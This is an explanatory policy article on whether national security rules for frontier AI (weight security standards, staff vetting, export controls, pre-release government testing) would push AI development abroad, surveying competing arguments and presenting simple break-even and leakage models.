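# Relocation of AI development in response to national security regulation

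## What could move abroad, and which security rules might move it

Governments have long regulated weapons, encryption and satellites for national security, and some now want to treat the most advanced AI the same way. The rules in force or under discussion would make developers guard their models against theft, screen their staff, keep foreign nationals away from certain systems, or wait for government tests before a release. Complying takes money and time, and the worry is that this will push AI development into countries without such rules.

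A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training is a long computation that uses huge amounts of data to produce a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run models, and the data centres that house them. A security mandate is a legal duty on a developer that a government justifies on national security grounds.

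### What can move

Different parts of an AI company can move abroad separately. Suppose a company is incorporated in Delaware, with researchers in San Francisco and chips in Texas. It could become an Irish company without moving any researchers or chips. It could stay American and put its next data centre in Norway. It could move a training run from Texas to rented chips in Canada, which its researchers would operate from San Francisco. Thirty of those researchers could leave for a laboratory in London while the company, its chips and its models stay where they are. Somebody could also copy the model weights to a disk in Singapore, with or without permission, and leave everything else in place.

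"AI development moves abroad" can refer to existing training, new data centres, researchers, legal domicile (the country under whose law a company is incorporated) or model weights. Ownership can also move abroad without the developer relocating. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but the laboratory is still based in London.

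Model weights are far easier to move abroad than the means of making them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Those models are old, but the figures show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. A thief who has the weights avoids the whole cost of training and needs only some chips and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

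A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, notes that a trained model can run on entirely separate infrastructure from the machines that trained it, but that using it at scale can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training did. A foreign state that stole a copy would have a working model, but it would still need data centres to serve hundreds of millions of people.

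Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the technical ideas behind advanced models, which exist in source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' heads. Some of them can be explained in a brief conversation. A government could therefore keep every weight file inside the country and still lose much of the knowledge used to make it.

### Relocation, displacement, arbitrage and leakage

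Relocation means moving existing training, staff or legal domicile to another country, and it is the easiest kind of move to notice. Displacement means that new investment, hiring or customers go to other countries or foreign rivals while the regulated company stays. The imaginary company's Norwegian data centre counts as displacement if the company would have built it in Texas without the rule. Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have built without the rule.

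Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that laxer rules apply to the same activity. A company can do this by relocating, but sometimes paperwork is enough. For example, a company might escape a duty by assigning a model to a foreign subsidiary and changing nothing else. Relocation can also happen without arbitrage, as when a company moves abroad for cheap electricity.

Leakage is the share of a rule's intended reduction in harm that is lost because the activity continues elsewhere. Suppose a country hosts ten large training runs a year, each with 10 units of expected harm from theft of the weights. A new security rule halves this to 5 units per run, with the aim of cutting the total from 100 to 50. But two of the runs move abroad, where their weights are as exposed as before, so the total falls only to 60 (eight runs at 5 units and two at 10). The rule has removed 40 units of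 expected harm instead of the intended 50, so leakage is 10/50, or 20%.

More generally, let *m* be the share of runs that leave, and let the harm per run be *h* without the rule, *r* under the rule and *a* abroad. Then:

leakage = *m* × (*a* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*)

Leakage depends heavily on the destination. If the two runs go somewhere with worse protection, at 20 units each, leakage rises to 60%. Above 30 units each, it passes 100%, and the world would have been safer without the rule. If they go to a country with an equally effective rule, *a* equals *r* and leakage is zero, even though a fifth of the industry has left. Nobody can estimate these numbers for actual AI theft, so the formula is mainly useful for separating the question of how much development leaves from the question of how much worse protection is where it goes.

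### Security rules and their legal force

The rules that might drive developers out of the United States are a mixture of voluntary schemes, state laws, proposals and old statutes that officials have put to new uses. Most of them are not federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described US legislation on AI as largely stalled at the end of November 2026.

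Protection of the weights is the most technical of these duties. RAND's 2024 study supplied the usual yardstick, five security levels (SL1 to SL5) defined by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals, made with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
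- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, many intelligence agencies among them.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Each level adds measures to those of the level before. At SL1, a company gets much of its protection by using a modern cloud provider. By SL3 it has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and by SL4 it isolates the machines that store them and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND offered these benchmarks to inform security teams and said they were not a compliance regime.

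A non-profit task force that includes security staff from the AI companies has since drafted a standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections, in which the weights are kept in "enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building, constructed to the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding classified material. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which the draft acknowledges may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft has no legal force. If a government adopted something like it, the burden on companies would be heavy, but a company that had already built such a site would also find it awkward to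 leave behind.

For staff vetting, the same draft sorts every job into five tiers by access to the weights and has all staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Staff in higher tiers must report foreign contacts and tell the company about travel, and the people with custody of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state, and suggest that companies may need government help or new legal powers.

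Export controls already provide a legal basis for limits on foreign nationals. They require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. They also cover deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. How far these controls apply to AI is disputed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could access two of its models.

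That order also controlled access, since it covered people who only use a model over the internet. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department power over remote access, was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked that power.

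Federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

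An earlier version of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final text cut the window to 30 days. Competitiveness is a broader concern than relocation, but it was enough to shorten a voluntary review.

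Voluntary schemes can still affect what developers do. Later in June, Mayer Brown notes, another developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The law firm Skadden thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). At the end of September, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's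 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Government power to block training is only a proposal, and its most prominent advocate runs a frontier developer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for federal legislation. Stanton gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
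- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, under a defined administrative process.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.
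- Legislation would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposal therefore comes with strict export controls on chips, a ban on Chinese remote use of data centres, and strong protection for weights. Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions).

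Congress may take up ideas like these after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. States are further along than Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. At the time, a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

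### Why the place of training matters

A model is equally dangerous wherever it was trained. If spies copy the weights from a poorly secured data centre in a third country, they get the same model they would have got from Texas, and they can use it to attack the same hospitals and power grids. But a government's powers depend heavily on location. Inspectors need legal access to a site, and an order to halt a training run has little effect if the chips are in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

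A strict rule that pushes training abroad can leave the danger in place and make it harder for the government to monitor. When training happens at home, officials can learn that a run has begun, test the model before release and hear about a theft. Once it has moved abroad, they may have to rely on the company's goodwill or on foreign intelligence. Voluntary cooperation could also suffer, because the June order depends on developers choosing to show unreleased models to American security agencies, and a company that had left to escape those agencies would presumably be less willing to do so.

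How much oversight the government loses depends on what moves abroad. If a company changes only its legal domicile, American inspectors can still reach its chips and staff. If it trains its models abroad but remains an American company, American courts can still summon its executives. Researchers who resign and scatter are probably the worst case for oversight, because the government then has no building to inspect or licence to revoke.

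A developer that moves abroad may face regulation there too. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on models identified by the amount of computation used to train them. Britain's government came to office in 2024 promising to regulate the development of the most advanced models, but Ritchie and colleagues found a year later that it had not yet done so.

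## The main views on whether security rules drive AI development abroad

Companies have warned since at least 2023 that regulation would drive AI development away. Most were talking about the EU's AI Act, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks, or British copyright law. It isn't clear how well their warnings apply to security mandates, because a duty to secure model weights burdens a company differently from a duty to respect copyright.

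There are four main views. Some people think costly rules will drive developers out. Others think developers will stay, either because leaving would cost too much or because the government would stop them. Some worry that companies will stay but lose customers to foreign rivals. Others think the danger is real, but that governments can address it by coordinating or by applying their rules abroad. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example that American developers are stuck in the United States and would still lose business because of security rules.

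### Costly rules drive developers out

In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety and security protocols and test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, predicting that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

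OpenAI was talking about staff, and Lofgren about legal domicile and product releases, none of which would require a company to move its chips. They were also talking about leaving California, which is much easier than leaving the United States. OpenAI preferred federal regulation, which a company can't escape by moving to another state. So the letter is weak evidence that security rules would drive companies out of the country.

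OpenAI made an international version of the argument a few months later. The British government was consulting on whether copyright holders should be able to stop AI companies from training on their work. The fullest statement is in OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI development is international, so a company can choose where to train its models.
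2. Companies make that choice on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance.
3. Complex and expensive compliance requirements therefore give them a reason to train elsewhere.
4. Researchers gather where the training happens.
5. So a country that adopts such requirements will lose training, and then researchers.

The argument doesn't show how strong the reason to leave is. OpenAI had only a small research and engineering staff in Britain at the time, and it warned specifically that a worse legal climate would make it difficult to expand there. Deciding not to expand a small foreign operation is very different from leaving the country where a company has nearly everything. OpenAI also argued that Britain should get its law right before anyone invests, because large infrastructure projects are long-term commitments of capital and people. Those commitments also make it hard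 to leave once the money is spent.

The argument that security rules drive AI development abroad is stronger for companies that don't exist yet, because their founders have no data centres to abandon. OpenAI wrote that a British researcher who wants to start an AI company will compare the laws and operating costs of different countries.

Regulation is only one of the things that might push a company abroad. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes a submission in which Anthropic told the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs. If companies weigh infrastructure alongside compliance, as OpenAI says, then a country with plenty of electricity can adopt stricter rules than a country without it before companies leave.

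### Developers would lose too much, or the government would stop them

Anders Woodruff set out the opposite case in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape the American government's control altogether, perhaps because of restrictive federal rules. The argument has these steps:

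1. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it. If it went on using American cloud providers, the government could still put pressure on it.
2. It could not do this secretly. The move would involve hundreds or thousands of staff and millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand.
3. The president could block the move without new legislation, using export controls and emergency powers over foreign transactions.
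4. The president would probably want to. Officials would see the departure as a threat to national security, and much of Congress and the public would support stopping it.
5. A company that left its American assets behind would lose its competitive position, unless it was already extremely far ahead.
6. So frontier developers will probably stay, and they can't use relocation as a bargaining chip.

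Woodruff conveys how strongly the US government would react by comparing the move to Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announcing that it was relocating to Canada.

Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. The US defence secretary had just announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Some Europeans suggested that the company should move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht replied that they were treating a frontier developer as a software company whose engineers might be persuaded to move. He describes such companies instead as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". He argued that no group of Western democracies could offer Anthropic comparable compute in time, and that the company also needed American capital markets for a planned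 sale of shares. He also thought Anthropic was unlikely to accept even a temporary setback, because it believed the next few years would be decisive.

Leicht also thought a public European offer would do harm, because it would force Anthropic to refuse loudly to avoid looking disloyal. The offer would give the company no leverage, since the administration knew Anthropic couldn't leave.

The two arguments depend on different conditions. Woodruff's relies heavily on the government's willingness to act, and would be much weaker if a president were happy to see a company leave. Leicht's points about compute and capital would hold even if the US government did nothing, but they would weaken if other countries built enough data centres.

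They also disagree about slower moves. Woodruff expects even a gradual shift of staff and data centres to provoke a substantial backlash. Leicht thinks allied democracies could host a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business, provided they work closely with Washington and don't present the plan as taking American companies away. If Leicht is right, a developer could considerably reduce its exposure to American rules without announcing a departure.

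The argument that AI development will stay in the United States is weakest when it comes to people. Woodruff accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that they could remember enough to compete with American companies. RAND's work on algorithmic secrets gives some reason to question that doubt, since some of the important ideas can be explained in a short conversation. Export controls can also keep existing companies in the United States, but they can't make founders start new ones there.

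### The company stays and foreign rivals gain

Even if no American developer leaves, security rules could shift AI development abroad by making American products slower, more expensive or unavailable while foreign ones improve.

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) made an argument of this kind to the White House, which was collecting comments for a national AI plan. OpenAI complained that laws passed by individual American states gave China the benefit of "regulatory arbitrage". Its reasoning was roughly:

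1. Such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.
2. They could impose burdensome requirements on the companies that obey them, and may leave those companies with worse training data.
3. America's lead is not wide and is narrowing, so Chinese developers are in a position to benefit.
4. So China gains on American developers, although nobody has moved.

This use of the phrase is unusual because OpenAI was describing a rival that already has laxer rules. OpenAI's complaint was about competition. Abiri reads the passage as a warning that AI development will move to countries with minimal oversight, which OpenAI did not claim.

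OpenAI gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models it described as state-subsidised and free to use. It expected China to press countries that wanted help with infrastructure to adopt them. When a customer switches to such a model, an American developer loses revenue, and the customer may come to depend on Chinese technology. OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047, and to offer companies a voluntary partnership instead.

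The argument applies to some security mandates better than others. In September 2023 the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman published *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a list of the questions that decide whether American regulation would make the country lose its lead. It notes that some rules, especially limits on publishing research and sharing model weights, slow foreign developers more than American ones. A Chinese company that can no longer copy an American model has to spend its own money and chips to catch up. So a rule that protects weights against theft could widen the American lead even if it is expensive to follow.

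Limits on foreign access have a different effect, because a German manufacturer that can't use an American model because its staff are foreign nationals will probably buy another model. OpenAI seems to have had both effects in mind when it told the White House that any controls on model weights should balance protecting American intellectual property against getting American models adopted ahead of Chinese ones.

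AI development can also move to friendly countries, and Leicht would welcome some of this. A country that hosts an American developer's data centres gains influence over the company, because it can threaten to shut them down if the company breaks a contract to supply its latest models. Leicht suggests that a group of countries able to switch off 10% of the world's compute for running AI models could drive up prices everywhere, much as oil producers with small market shares have done. American officials may find this less appealing, because security rules that push new data centres to Norway or Canada give those allies leverage that only Washington used to have.

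### Governments can coordinate or make their rules reach abroad

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) take seriously the risk that AI developers will move abroad, but they still support regulation. They want governments to regulate partly through compute providers, the companies that run large data centres. Providers would secure their sites, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check what those customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

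If only one country did this, Heim and colleagues warn, providers and customers might shift to countries with lighter rules. Customers already use data centres remotely, and the big providers already have sites in many countries, so the market could rearrange itself fairly easily. Malicious users and high-risk projects would have the most to gain from moving, which would undermine the purpose of the rule. Heim and colleagues therefore propose an international scheme. In outline:

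1. Oversight by one country alone encourages providers and customers to move.
2. Wherever they go, frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The United States and its allies control the manufacture of those chips.
4. They can therefore refuse to supply countries that don't adopt adequate oversight.
5. If enough countries adopt it, developers have nowhere useful to flee to.

Heim and colleagues suggest an international body for compute similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk losing easy access to American banks. Heim and colleagues also suggest a "club" whose members get the best chips in return for following its rules. The club is meant to eliminate leakage by making protection abroad as good as protection at home.

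Getting governments to join is the difficult part. Nearly every government opposes organised crime, but some might welcome AI companies that face burdensome rules elsewhere. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. Withholding chips could also hurt the American chip industry, and the threat only works while the United States and its partners keep their lead in making them. Abiri sharply criticises what governments have agreed so far. He finds only one binding commitment, to meet again, in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and others signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023.

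A government can also act without partners by regulating everyone who sells to its citizens. Wiener wrote SB 1047 this way. When OpenAI predicted that companies would leave California, he called it a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill would cover any company that offered its services to Californians, even if its head office was elsewhere.

That is a good answer to companies that want to keep their customers, but it doesn't address Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would stop releasing models in California. It's also less useful for security rules than for consumer protection. A developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally has no customers in the regulating country, but spies can still steal the weights.

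### The record of threats to leave

The best-known threat to leave came from OpenAI and lasted about two days. On Wednesday 24 May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. The next day, the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, accused Altman of attempted blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). On Friday, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

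Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from the European market, not to move AI development. The Decoder (2023) thought it obvious that OpenAI would not hand more than 500 million potential customers to Google. Altman also had a reason to speak up then, since the rules were still in draft. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* quotes him as saying that the current draft was overregulation, but that he had heard it would "get pulled back". By early 2025, after the Act became law, OpenAI was telling the British government that it was actively engaged with the EU's AI Office and had asked for less burdensome disclosure rules.

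OpenAI's prediction about SB 1047 was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Defending his bill in a press release reproduced on the website Longterm Wiki, Wiener wrote that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and that it never came true.

The state later passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires advanced AI companies to report catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers. It lacks the outside audits that SB 1047 originally included. A month after SB 53 came into force, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

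Threats like these are weak evidence of intent because they are easy to make, and a company that would never leave still gains by making one if lawmakers can't tell that it is bluffing. For example, if 5 of 100 companies facing a new rule would really leave, all 5 might threaten to, along with 57 of the other 95. The chance that a company making the threat would leave is then 5 in 62, or about 8%, which is little more than the 5% chance before it made the threat. If only 5 of the 95 bluffed, the chance would be 50%. Threats deserve more attention when they are expensive to make, for instance when a company has already paid for a foreign site and started moving its staff.

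It is just as easy to read too much into a company's decision to stay. Suppose a security rule costs a company $300 million a year and moving would cost it $2 billion a year. The company will stay and be $300 million a year worse off. An observer can infer only that the rule costs less than $2 billion a year, which could still be a very heavy burden. The company may also have cut its hiring or put its next data centre abroad. And if lawmakers weakened the rule after the company threatened to leave, nobody will find out what it would have done under the original.

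### Abiri's criticism of the flight argument

Abiri treats the fear that developers will move abroad as part of a larger mistake he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race in AI. People who hold this belief have to assume that oversight slows developers down a lot, and they point to compliance costs, delays, and the loss of talent and capital to other countries. Abiri thinks the evidence for all of this is poor.

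On talent and capital, he relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Europe has stricter digital regulation than the United States and a weaker technology industry. Bradford blames that weakness much more on shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than on the regulation. On this account, Europe could have repealed its digital rules and still have lost companies to America.

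Abiri also denies that China is a haven from regulation. China has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. That is much longer than the 30 days of voluntary testing in the American order of June 2026.

Abiri's more ambitious claim is that good rules can help the companies they bind. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision, and participating firms raised 15% more funding. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced industry fees and other reforms. Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. He accepts that bad rules exist, and cites a study that found the Dodd-Frank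 Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Firms apply to join a sandbox because they expect it to help them, so their success provides little evidence about the effects of a rule they would rather avoid. The drug figures compare a fast, well-funded regulator with a slow one, but a company choosing between countries may be comparing a fast regulator with none.

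The best reply to Abiri is that some security mandates are burdensome however well a government drafts them. Clearer guidance wouldn't make it easier to train one model across several isolated sites, for example. Bradford's explanation of Europe's weakness can also be used against Abiri, because it lists restrictive immigration policy as a cause. A rule that keeps foreign researchers away from advanced models affects an AI company in much the same way as a restrictive visa system, even if the government calls it an export control.

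Abiri's criticism has some support, though, because protecting weights benefits the company that paid to train them, and a sensible developer would spend part of what security rules require on this anyway. That is much less true of limits on foreign staff. His criticism is therefore strongest against the claim that regulation in general drives companies out, and weaker against security rules that take away people or ways of working that a developer needs.

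### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how heavily the rules would burden AI developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the US starts with about ten times as much compute as China. If security mandates have that small an effect, hardly any company has a reason to leave, and foreign rivals gain almost nothing. But it would be a mistake to apply that figure to the strictest security proposals, which could change where and how a company trains its models.

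How much a security rule slows AI development also depends on what companies already do. Stein-Perlman notes that a rule slows nobody down if the leading developers follow it anyway, though it then adds little safety. Anthropic's decision to delay training, partly to secure its weights, suggests that some of the delay would occur without a law.

People also disagree about what can move. OpenAI writes as if companies can train models wherever the law is most convenient and researchers will follow. Woodruff and Leicht think that chips and capital keep the companies where they are. Both could be right about different things, since a researcher can change countries in a few weeks, much faster than anyone could move a large data centre. It is therefore risky to assume that everything else will stay because the chips do.

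Finally, a government's power to stop a company from leaving differs from its power to regulate that company abroad. Stein-Perlman considered two questions particularly important: whether a developer can "effectively move" to escape American rules, and whether the United States can make its rules bind people abroad. The United States might be able to keep every American developer at home but be unable to make a Chinese developer protect its weights. No company would relocate in that case, but OpenAI's complaint about uneven enforcement would still apply.

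## How costly a rule must be before leaving pays

A company that leaves a country to escape a rule saves the cost of complying, but it gives up whatever made the country a good place to work. A simple model of this choice yields a break-even cost, above which leaving pays. The company in this model cares only about money, not patriotism, family ties or the founders' opinions about AI.

### The break-even condition

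Suppose the home country's rule costs a company *C* a year in extra spending and lost output. *C* excludes anything the company would have spent on security without the rule, since it would still spend that abroad. The destination's own rules cost *C′* a year, so moving saves *C* − *C′* a year.

A company that leaves loses its location advantage, *R*, the yearly value of being where it is. This might come from faster construction, nearby investors or a large pool of experienced staff. The company also pays a one-off moving cost, *F*. Multiplying *F* by the discount rate *r*, the yearly return the company could earn by investing the money instead, turns it into a yearly cost. At a rate of 10%, a $10 billion move is equivalent to giving up $1 billion a year indefinitely.

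Leaving pays only if:

*C* − *C′* > *R* + *rF*

So the break-even cost of the home rule is *C′* + *R* + *rF*.

The numbers in this example are invented. A frontier developer has a yearly budget of $50 billion and a location advantage worth 5% of it. Moving would cost $10 billion, and the discount rate is 10%. The company is also planning a new data centre, and the best foreign site for it is only slightly worse than the best one at home. Figures for the data centre are shares of its own yearly cost.

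| | Existing company | New data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rules abroad (*C′*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Lost location advantage (*R*) | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Moving cost per year (*rF*) | 2.0% | 0% |
| Break-even cost of the home rule | 7.5% | 1.3% |

Now suppose the home rule costs 2%. Leaving would save the company 1.5% of its budget but cost it 7%, so it stays. Building the new data centre abroad would also save 1.5% but cost only 0.8%, so the company builds it there, and the rule displaces investment without making any company relocate.

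The existing company's break-even is higher if it expects the rule to be temporary. To recover $10 billion in five years, it would need about $2.6 billion a year instead of $1 billion, which raises the break-even to 10.8%, not counting the cost of moving back.

A moving cost of $10 billion is probably low for a frontier developer. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35–60 billion to build, including $7–12 billion for land and construction. A company can ship or sell its chips, but it can't move the land and buildings. It also earns nothing from chips in transit. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values an hour of lost computing on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at the rental price of $2.40, and describes this as a likely lower bound for a specialised AI laboratory. At that price,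 leaving a million chips idle for six months would cost about $10.5 billion.

The location advantage for a new site seems small. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay reduced the American site's lifetime value by about $550 million, or 5.5%, and put it behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The sites in those three countries must therefore be worth within about 5.5% of the American site without the delay. This is only a rough guide to *R*, because a share of lifetime value isn't the same as a share of yearly cost, and the modelled site is too small to train frontier models.

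### When the government can block the move

The government may block a company's attempt to leave. Let *p* be the chance that this happens, and *L* the company's resulting loss, for example from penalties and cancelled federal contracts. Assume that the company pays the moving cost only if it succeeds in leaving.

A successful move gains the company *C* − *C′* − *R* − *rF* a year. Dividing this by *r* gives its value today. The attempt pays only if that value, multiplied by the chance of success (1 − *p*), exceeds the expected loss *pL*. Rearranging gives:

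*C* − *C′* > *R* + *rF* + *rL* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the company would lose $20 billion if the government blocked its move. A 50% chance of being blocked adds $2 billion a year to the cost of trying, which raises the break-even cost of the rule from 7.5% of the budget to 11.5%. An 80% chance raises it to 23.5%. As the chance of being blocked approaches 100%, no rule is costly enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

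This deterrent is weaker for new investment. A company that builds one data centre in Canada has less to lose than one that tries to move everything there, and officials may not object.

### When the rule follows the company

A government can also reduce what a company saves by moving. If the home rule applies to the company wherever it operates, the company pays *C* abroad too, plus the cost of any local rules. It saves nothing, so leaving can't pay as long as the home country has any location advantage.

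A rule can keep new sites at home even if only part of its cost applies abroad. Suppose half the cost of the 2% rule applies to the company's foreign data centres. By building abroad, the company escapes 1% but pays 0.5% under local rules. It saves 0.5%, which is less than the 0.8% it loses by building there, so it now builds at home. The break-even cost of the rule for a new site has doubled to 2.6%.

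Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving therefore depends on what the rule applies to. A duty to test each model before release applies wherever the model is trained, so the company can't avoid it by training in Norway. A building standard for American data centres applies only in America, unless the government extends it to every place where an American company keeps its weights. Even then, the company might escape the standard by moving its legal domicile abroad, and a founder who hasn't yet incorporated could avoid it by incorporating abroad.

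### Why clusters can bear extra costs, up to a point

So far the location advantage has been a fixed number, but part of it may come from other companies being nearby. In *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, Baldwin and Krugman (2002) studied what agglomeration, the clustering of an industry in one place, means for taxes.

The model has two countries, with entrepreneurs who can move between them and workers who can't. Entrepreneurs who gather in one country spend their incomes there, which enlarges the local market. They also make more goods locally, so people there pay less in trade costs. Both effects attract more entrepreneurs, but competition discourages them, because each new firm takes customers from the firms already there. Once trade is open enough, the attraction outweighs the competition and the whole industry ends up in one country.

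An entrepreneur in the cluster then earns more than he would by moving away alone. Baldwin and Krugman call the ratio of the two the agglomeration rent, Ω. If *t* is the tax rate at home and *t\** the rate abroad, entrepreneurs stay as long as:

Ω × (1 − *t*) ≥ 1 − *t\**

For example, suppose clustering raises earnings by 10%, so that Ω is 1.1, and the foreign tax rate is 20%. The home country can then tax at up to about 27% before anyone gains by leaving. Baldwin and Krugman expect the home government to set its tax just low enough that the other country doesn't find it worthwhile to take the industry by undercutting it.

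They thought this might explain why taxes in Europe hadn't collapsed as trade opened up. Between 1965 and 2000, corporate taxes were consistently higher in the rich core, including Germany and France, than in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, and the gap widened until the mid-1980s. They measured taxes as a share of national income, a measure they admitted was crude.

The danger begins when a rule costs more than the limit. Baldwin and Krugman warn that if capital leaves, the cluster weakens, so the loss may be irreversible. In an invented example, ten AI companies each have a break-even of 7.5%, as in the table, and each departure reduces the location advantage of those that remain by half a percentage point. A rule costing 7.2% drives nobody out. Then one company leaves for an unrelated reason, such as cheaper electricity. The break-even for the other nine falls to 7.0%, so leaving now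 pays for all of them, and each further departure makes it pay more. If they all settle in the same foreign city, repealing the rule won't bring them back, because the cluster is now there.

AI companies may be less prone to this than the example suggests. If their location advantage comes mainly from chips, electricity and capital, one company's departure needn't harm the rest. It might even help them by leaving them more electricity and experienced staff.

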